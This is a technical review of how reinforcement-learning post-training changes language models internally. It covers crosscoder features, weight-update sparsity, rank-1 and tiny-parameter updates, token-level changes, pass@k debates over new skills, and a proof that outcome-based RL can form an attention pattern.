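Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding the distilled model's own direction did. But neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. Distillation therefore seems to have changed how later parts of the network respond to a signal already present in the base model. A later head could have gained a new function, or an existing head could have started to receive a different input.

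This fits Venhoff and colleagues' result for the same pair of models, where the hybrid recovered none of the gap. In both cases, steering the base Llama model failed to reproduce what the distilled model does. But the finding may not carry over to RL, because the distilled model was trained with SFT alone. The direction is also at most part of the mechanism, because it is active through much of the text and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it.

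### Crosscoders and features that look exclusive

Crosscoders offer a way to search for differences between models without first choosing a behaviour to steer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two or more models on the same token and describes them with one shared set of features:

z = σ(W_base h_base + W_trained h_trained + b)

reconstruction of h_base = D_base z

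reconstruction of h_trained = D_trained z

Here h_base and h_trained are the two models' activations, the W matrices and b are learned, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate vector in each model, given by a column of D_base or D_trained. If a feature's vector has near-zero length in the base model but not in the trained one, the feature looks exclusive to the trained model.

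Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain why this appearance can be false. The original crosscoders keep features sparse by penalising the lengths of their vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature with activation 1 contributes 0.3 to the base model and 1.0 to the trained model. If the vectors have lengths p and q and the penalty has a weight of 0.6, the crosscoder minimises

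(0.3 − p)² + (1.0 − q)² + 0.6(p + q)

The minimum is at p = 0 and q = 0.7. The feature looks exclusive to the trained model, although the base model had it at 30% of the strength, so reweighting would look like the creation of a new feature. The same mistake can occur when a crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. BatchTopK crosscoders, which limit how many features can be active instead of penalising lengths, largely avoided this problem. But they still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate at different times.

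#### Crosscoders on RL-trained models

RL seems to produce few exclusive features. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained SFT and RL versions of the same models on the same data, and found many features nearly exclusive to the SFT versions but few nearly exclusive to the RL versions. Their crosscoders penalised vector lengths, which tends to inflate the number of exclusive features, so the penalty is unlikely to explain why RL had so few.

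In the base Qwen3-4B model, Shi and colleagues also amplified 50 features that were more active after RL. The base model then correctly answered 21% to 38% of the questions that only the RL-trained version had got right. Because the base model had failed all of these questions, any disturbance that changed its answers could raise the score but not lower it.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (*Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) used BatchTopK crosscoders and found no feature that belonged mainly to JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, an RL-trained version of a distilled Qwen model. To measure how often the shared features were active in each model, they ran each model's activations through the crosscoder separately. After RL, a feature for "Wait" was active 34% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 52% more often. This is direct evidence of reweighting, though in a model that had already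 learned to reason from R1's answers.

#### One feature for tool use

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools in a fixed format. In a test on 40 prompts, strengthening one feature exclusive to the trained model raised the share of responses that named an available tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 48 to 82).

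However, the feature was exclusive by design, because the researchers used a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model and forces their vectors to zero in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced this design and tested it on artificial data whose true features were known. The dedicated feature crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of them concepts that both models shared.

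Larger groups of features that were not forced to be exclusive had similar effects. Strengthening 38 shared features raised the tool score by 62.5 points, and strengthening 33 features from a standard crosscoder raised it by 70. Shportko and colleagues did all this steering in the RL-trained model, so they did not test whether the exclusive feature could produce tool calls in the base model.

The score also seems to measure readiness to call a tool more than skill at using one. Replacing the RL-trained model's activations with the crosscoder's imperfect reconstructions was enough on its own to raise its score from 19% to an average of 50%. The same replacement raised the base model's score from 0% to 6.8%, although the base model never produced the required format. The exclusive feature responds to formatting markers, such as the tag that opens a tool call, and RL may well have created a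 feature for that unfamiliar template. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that the base model could not use tools, and they did not try prompts designed to bring out that ability.

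## Changes too small or too spread out to show as heads

Searches for reasoning heads assume that a few heads account for much of the gain from RL. If RL instead changes thousands of components slightly, no single head will stand out.

*Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) reports such a change in OLMo-3-7B. The study follows the model through pretraining, mid-training and RL-Zero, which applies RL directly to the base model. On arithmetic, GSM8K and MATH problems, pass@32 levelled off during pretraining, while pass@1 stayed far lower. The study used activation patching to investigate what later closed this gap.

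### Greedy and distributional patching

The study measured whether each patch recovered the model's top answer (the greedy measure) and how much it changed the model's probabilities (the distributional measure). Suppose, hypothetically, that a wrong token has a probability of 0.41 and the right one 0.40, and that patching a head reverses them. The top answer is now correct, so the greedy score is high, but the probabilities have barely changed. The study calls heads with high greedy scores and near-zero distributional scores ghost heads.

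Ghost heads peaked whenever the training objective changed, then declined. During mid-training, the patching effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. RL-Zero then raised pass@1 without changing pass@32, and ghost heads did not return. Two further tests, one of noise sensitivity and one in which a verifier reranks the model's answers, supported the conclusion that RL had made diffuse changes across the whole model rather than reorganising individual circuits.

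A head with a useful new function should score high on both measures, so the absence of ghost heads does not rule out new reasoning heads. The unchanged pass@32 is also weak evidence against them. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. Training could raise its success rate to 60% and pass@32 would barely change, whatever happened inside the network.

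A change spread across many heads would be hard to detect by testing one head at a time. If a single token decides whether the answer is right, raising the chance of a right answer from 15% to 60% takes an increase of about 2.1 in that token's log-odds. If 200 heads contributed equally, each would add about 0.01, which could easily be smaller than the noise in a patching experiment.

RL's effect is not always so diffuse, however. When Zhu and colleagues patched Qwen3, single heads accounted for much of the shift towards think mode. At all three model sizes, the three most influential heads were among the 5% that attended most to the empty think block. RL may have had an unusually concentrated target here because the models already had a switch between two modes.

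### How sparse the weight update is

Comparing the weights before and after RL does not require choosing prompts or target tokens. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same in models trained with RL or preference optimisation, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After SFT, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. Nearly every layer and matrix changed to a similar extent, so the changes were not confined to a few heads.

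They then repeated a run of PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a 500-problem MATH set, compared with 69.8% after full training, so the other weights did not need to change. The chosen weights may not be special, though, because *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training random subsets of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models could match full RL, although smaller subsets needed higher learning rates.

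#### The effect of rounding

Later studies attribute much of the sparsity to rounding. Most models run with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a weight must change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its 16-bit value changes. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so changing its 16-bit value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

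Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small steps accumulate. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies during a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On an average step, 0.61% of the 16-bit values changed, compared with 99.46% of the 32-bit values.

More of the changes become visible over a whole run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL, with the lowest figures after unusually long training. They also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, since very small weights can change by less than this even in the 16-bit format. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

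Differences in learning rate may also exaggerate the contrast with SFT. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates used to train the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. For the PRIME model, the rate was 0.0000005 during RL and 40 times higher during the earlier SFT. The source of the training text seems to matter too, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged.

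Rounding does not explain where the visible changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* compared five RL runs from the same model and found that the weights changed in one layer's query matrix had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed bands that varied in density between heads and within them, so RL may alter some heads more than others. But the bands were similar across different training data and algorithms, so a dense band is not good evidence that a head has specialised in reasoning.

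### One direction per matrix

An update that touches many weights can still have a simple structure. If ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the first term adds σ₁u₁(v₁ · x) to the output, so the amount of u₁ added is proportional to how much of the pattern v₁ is in the input.

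Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only this first term, called the rank-1 component, for each matrix. They scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered on average 99.17% of the RL-trained model's reasoning performance. The method did not work nearly as well for SFT or distillation.

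This percentage is a share of the trained model's final accuracy, not of the gain from training. If a base model scored 60% and its trained version 80%, a rank-1 model at 99% of the trained score would reach 79.2%. It would recover 96% of the gain, which is still a large share for such a simple update.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is consistent with the rank-1 result because rank counts every non-zero term, however small, and many tiny terms may contribute almost nothing to accuracy.

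A rank-1 update can also change many heads at once. Each matrix has its own rank-1 component, and a query matrix produces the queries for all the heads in its layer. The vector u₁ contains a separate segment for each head, so whenever v₁ is present in the input, the update can alter every head's query. Cai, Cao and colleagues also found that updates to MLPs, especially in the middle and later layers, tracked accuracy more closely than updates to attention did. This is a correlation across checkpoints, but it is another reason to look for the gain outside heads too.

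### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on GSM8K to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

The method, called TinyLoRA, does not change just 13 of the model's weights. It replaces each matrix W with

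W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the strongest components of W, the P matrices are random and fixed, and v₁ to v₁₃ are the trained numbers. In the smallest versions, all the adapted matrices share these numbers. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reimplements TinyLoRA, counts 196 such matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. The 13 numbers can therefore slightly alter attention and MLP weights throughout the network.

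Some of the GSM8K gain may come from formatting or other test conditions. In another set of results in the study, the same untrained model scored 88.2%, and a version with 13 numbers trained on harder problems scored 91.8%. The gains on harder benchmarks are more convincing:

| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
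| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training only 13 parameters achieved about 66% of the average gain from full training, and training 196 achieved 87%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which seem too few to specify a new method of solving contest problems unless most of it was already in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. The results are limited to mathematics, and Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

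TinyLoRA's updates may also differ from those of ordinary GRPO. TinyLoRA works through each matrix's strongest directions, which *The Path Not Taken* found ordinary RL largely avoids. A tiny update can be enough for much of the gain even if full training achieves it by changing the weights differently.

### Few tokens change, but they matter

A small internal change can have large effects on a long answer because each token influences everything the model writes afterward. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions. One used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and the other used DAPO, a related method that allows larger changes. The researchers ran the base and trained models on text written by the trained model and compared their next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

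JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

The researchers then had one model write an answer and let the other choose the token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that changed, with their share of the answer in brackets.

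| RL recipe and test | Accuracy, base → RL | RL tokens put into base model's answers | Base tokens put into RL model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% → 25.5% | 38 (3.9%): above 25% | 29 (5.0%): below 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% → 44.8% | 280 (7.8%): above 44% | 173 (10.1%): below 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% → 12.7% | 13 (1.5%): above 14% | 31 (4.7%): below 4% |
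| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% → 32.0% | 230 (6.5%): above 33% | 181 (9.9%): below 4.5% |

A small share of the tokens was enough to transfer or remove the whole gain. The RL model's top token usually already had a high probability in the base model. Even where the models diverged, it was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO.

However, as in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the base model depended heavily on the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model processed the whole answer, determined where to intervene and supplied the tokens. The experiment shows that the base model can continue a good solution after these interventions, but not that it could have selected the positions and tokens itself.

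Sparse changes in the output do not imply sparse changes in the network either. Suppose training raises the logit of one token by 0.5 relative to its only competitor at every position. The token's probability rises from 50% to 62% where the two were tied, but only from 99.9% to 99.94% where it was already strongly favored. A diffuse shift could therefore change the text mainly where the base model was undecided. A single head that acted only at those positions could produce the same pattern of tokens. A diffuse shift cannot fully explain DAPO's changes, because DAPO also overturned some confident predictions.

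### Stronger and more varied connections after RL

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for a network-wide change. The study uses edge attribution patching to score the connections in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, where each pair is one model before and after RL or DPO. Its "activation intensity" is the average absolute score of all connections. It measures diversity partly by the entropy of the scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over more values.

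The results below are for the MATH benchmark, using an opening segment a tenth as long as the average answer.

| Starting model | Further training | Change in intensity | Entropy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | GRPO | +19% | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | PPO | +14% | 0.14 → 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | +24% | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | DPO | −1% | 0.16 → 0.13 |

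Most other settings gave similar results for PPO and GRPO. One exception was College Math, where GRPO slightly lowered DeepSeekMath's intensity at three of the four segment lengths. DPO had no consistent effect on intensity, and its effect on entropy varied with the benchmark. But only one pair used DPO, and its starting model and training data differed from those of the other pairs, so the contrast may not be due to DPO itself.

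The study scored connections between whole attention layers and MLPs, so these results are not evidence of new heads. A stronger connection from an attention layer could come from a change in one head, slight changes in all of its heads, or unchanged heads responding to different input. All the starting models had also been through SFT, so the study does not compare RL-trained models with models that had only been pretrained.

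The scores depend on gradients as well as activity, so they can rise when a component's output stays the same but the loss becomes more sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues computed the loss on each model's own answer, and these gradients tend to be small when a model is confident in its next token. Differences in wording or confidence could therefore change the scores. Using only questions that both models answered correctly makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the problems that RL taught the model to solve.

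### What a small update can do to one head

A small or low-rank update can redirect an existing circuit by slightly strengthening a signal that later heads already read. The 13-parameter result and the token swaps fit this kind of change well.

But a small update can also give one head a new function. Suppose a head reads a residual stream with 4,096 entries, each of magnitude 1, and training changes each weight in its query matrix by 0.0001, which is 0.5% of a weight of 0.02. Each query entry typically changes by about 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0064 if the signs of the weight changes are random, but by 0.0001 × 4,096, or about 0.41, if every weight change has the same sign as the input entry it multiplies.

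If the 128 query entries each change by 0.41 and these changes also line up with a token's key, whose entries are of size 1, the attention score rises by 128 × 0.41 / √128, or about 4.6. This multiplies the token's weight by about 100 before the softmax divides by the total. The head could now attend almost entirely to a kind of token it used to ignore. These numbers are invented and assume perfect alignment, which is unrealistic, but a rank-1 update is well suited to producing aligned changes because they all respond to the same input pattern.

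The size, sparsity and rank of an update therefore don't show whether it gave a head a new function or reweighted existing circuits. A more useful experiment would be to copy the trained weights of random groups of heads and MLPs into the starting checkpoint, gradually enlarging the groups. A steady rise in accuracy would suggest that the change is spread out. If accuracy jumped whenever a group included one particular head, that head would be worth testing with old and new weights on old and new inputs.

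## Training on skills the base model lacks

Most studies of RL start from models that can already solve some of the training problems, so RL has existing circuits to reweight. Training on a skill the starting model lacks would better test whether RL can build a new mechanism. But such a skill is hard to teach with GRPO, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are wrong.

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%, and the model would need about 625 groups to find a correct answer. Much of the evidence therefore concerns when training on easier problems helps with harder ones.

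It is also hard to show that a skill is absent, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. If 1,024 sampled answers are all wrong, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (a 95% upper bound).

### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. The mathematics experiments mainly used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions that other researchers had trained from them with GRPO. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Results were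 similar for coding and visual reasoning, though the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training.

In one RL training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved almost every problem that the RL-trained model solved. By contrast, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the RL result in two smaller models.

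Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning for five of the six AIME problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the RL-trained model. Guessing is also much less likely to produce a program that passes every test, and the coding results agree with the mathematics results. Guessing alone probably doesn't explain why base models catch up, but AIME scores after thousands of attempts per problem mean little.

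#### Prolonged training

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL. It trains DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with a version of GRPO modified to keep the model exploring, for example by periodically resetting the reference model. The ProRL paper argues that RL can greatly expand what a model can solve in areas where the starting model is weak.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of ProRL's developers, retested two ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*, using 3,404 questions and up to 16,384 attempts per question. The first model solved 36 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 163 that the starting model did solve. The second gained 48 and lost 175.

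Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% for the base model to 96% for ProRL, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, at 40% to 30%. ProRL was still ahead on three other puzzle tasks at the largest number of attempts tested, which is some evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

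A question that a model solves about once in several thousand attempts may count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next. This would create apparent gains and losses even between identical models, but in roughly equal numbers. Some of the 36 or 48 gains may therefore be due to chance, but the excess of losses is probably real.

#### Replies from 2026

Newer studies examine how a model can gain the ability to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one.

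*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that these losses hide real gains. It tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable. Restricting updates to questions that went unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Plain GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that are all wrong, so the gain must depend on later successes or on an update rule that also penalises all-wrong groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the limits of standard RLVR to the missing signal and proposes a curriculum as the remedy.

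Pass@256 is an average over problems, so it can fall after RL even if the model has learned to solve some new ones.

### Composing skills the model already has

Familiar benchmarks make it hard to know what a model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, giving the functions uninformative names such as func_16. They then hid the definitions and used RL to train the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another.

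RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, but after RL on pairs, the model could handle longer combinations it had not seen in training. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same kind of problem did not have this effect. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, if the model already knew the basic operations.

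These results may explain why pass@k studies disagree. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the model before RL caught up with the RL-trained model at large k on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on compositions of two. With three or more functions, the RL-trained model kept a large lead even at large k. Yuan and colleagues argue that the studies that found no new skills used tasks on which the base model already had a decent pass@k.

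Other studies support the idea that training problems must require composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that combined two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with combinations.

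In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the structure of Countdown solutions. RL-trained models could use more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, so they had learned more than how to extend the same solution. They learned expressions that split the work evenly before deeply nested ones, and some nested forms remained difficult.

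But a model still needs occasional success to learn to combine skills through RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that models that had mastered every component skill could fail to improve under RL if they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combined problems produced some successes, and RL then improved performance substantially.

#### Rewards for partial success

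Partial credit can give a model a training signal before it fully solves any problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming problems that the starting model never solved. The model first trained on a reward equal to the share of tests its program passed, and then on a reward given only for passing every test. For about 450 steps of the second phase, it solved under 1% of the problems. It then suddenly began using a strategy that worked, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

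Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026) tested this on a simpler task, writing one particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task, but one that started at about 0.5% did not. They conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviours the model almost never produces at first. However, a reward for getting closer to one fixed answer gradually reveals that answer, so their result is weaker evidence about learning a general skill.

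### Experiments that control pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue chose all of their model's training data for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained the 100-million-parameter model on synthetic word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

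RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining. Training with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. RL worked best on problems slightly beyond what the model could do reliably.

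Another experiment varied how often simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar setting appeared in pretraining. RL included the new setting in every case. RL produced transfer to that setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when pretraining exposure was 1%, but not when it was 0% or 0.1%. Pretraining therefore had to supply the basic skills, but not examples of long combinations of them.

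#### Chess models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. They ran the RL experiments on four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters.

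Lower pretraining loss predicted higher pass@1 after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest RL compute budget and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. However, pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could track how RL changed the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. They think this mixture explains why pass@16 barely changed.

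The base model may already have a move even if it appears in fewer than 5% of attempts. A move that appears in 4% of attempts has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 independent attempts, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

### A proof that RL can form an attention pattern

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that a small transformer can learn to reason step by step when the reward depends only on its final answer. The input lists the arrows between consecutive points of two separate n-point chains, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one.

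They also proved, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one step. The model therefore has to write intermediate points.

#### What attention learns

The transformer has one attention layer and no MLP, and it uses attention scores directly instead of passing them through a softmax. At each step, the current point gives a score of α to the arrow that leaves it, β to the arrow that enters it and γ to every other arrow. Each arrow adds its score to the logits of the two points it connects. In the middle of a chain, this gives

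logit of the next point = α + γ

logit of the previous point = β + γ

logit of another middle point = 2γ

Suppose each chain has four points and the model is at the second point of one of them, with α = 1 and β = γ = 0.5. It has about a 27% chance of moving to the next point. If training raised only α, to 6, the chance would be about 98%. These numbers are invented, but the theorem likewise predicts that policy gradient makes steps forward more likely and steps backward or to the other chain less likely.

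Under the theorem's conditions, training leads the model to follow the right chain directly to its end, even though a model that moved back and forth along that chain before reaching the end could also earn a high reward.

#### The condition on the training data

The proof requires a share c of the training examples to start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Training then needs at most on the order of n²/(cε²) time for every step to be forward with probability at least 1 − ε. The learned behaviour also works from starting points farther from the end than any in training. For technical reasons, the theorem excludes examples of intermediate length, though experiments succeeded with them.

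If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's outputs barely change for a training time that grows exponentially with n. On a long route, an untrained model will almost certainly jump to a distant point before reaching an end. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its reward gives almost no information about which steps to reinforce.

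Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this prediction on systems of arithmetic equations with two language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a model pretrained on easier versions of the task.

| RL training problems | Accuracy on hard problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy on hard problems, task-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Mixture from easy to hard | 96.2% | 84.8% |
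| Mixture without the hardest | 91.6% | 78.7% |

#### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the model already slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones. It also fixes what each arrow contributes when read, so training changes only which arrows the model reads. The theorem therefore proves that RL can develop a weak preference into a reliable attention pattern, but not that it can create the pattern without an initial preference. In further experiments, the main results held when both parts of the attention layer were trained from small random weights.

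A large model has many more ways to improve than the one-layer model, which has no other heads to strengthen. The large model may already have induction heads or similar ones, and RL could strengthen those instead of forming a new pattern. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model followed the efficient method on a version of the task with a single chain of equations. But they examined the written solutions, not the attention heads behind them.

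### Why new answers do not identify new heads

A model can solve new problems with existing heads. In the string task, it can write down the first function's output and then apply the second function to that text. Training could teach the model to write this intermediate result without changing the heads that support each function.

Small improvements in each step can also look like a new ability. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves a 20-step problem about 0.08% of the time and its pass@128 is about 10%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% raises the solve rate to 36% and pass@128 to nearly 100%, even if the model uses the same heads.

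In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with an unfamiliar number system. Some versions learned to work forward through a problem, some learned to work backward, and others learned both methods but chose between them at random. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only and backward-only versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The versions that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. They classified the methods from the written answers, so they could not tell whether choosing between them required new heads.

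A model can also start using different heads for problems it could already solve. In pretraining studies, the leading heads for grammatical agreement changed while accuracy stayed high. So although a base model could already solve the 29 school-level problems in repeated attempts, its RL-trained version may have used a different circuit.

### The missing head-level experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare attention heads before and after RL on a skill that researchers had first shown the base model lacked. Park et al. and Zhu et al. studied mathematics that their starting models could already partly do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final output distribution rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors, but arithmetic is also a familiar skill.

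*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* comes closest to testing this, because it compared circuits before and after training on a new task. The base model's circuit contained 297 heads, and the RL-trained model's about 296. RL preserved about 68% of the original heads, so roughly 94 heads in the later circuit were not in the earlier one.

However, each circuit includes about half of the model's heads, so a random set of 296 heads would contain about 51% of the original circuit. The 68% overlap is therefore weaker evidence of continuity than it appears. The 94 added heads are not good evidence of new functions either, because the study does not show that the base model lacked the skill.

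The 100-million-parameter models of Zhang, Neubig and Yue would suit this experiment because researchers know exactly what the pretraining data contained and the models are small enough to train repeatedly. Researchers could compare RL runs that learn to solve problems with 15 to 20 operations with runs that do not, then test each important head with old and new weights on old and new inputs.
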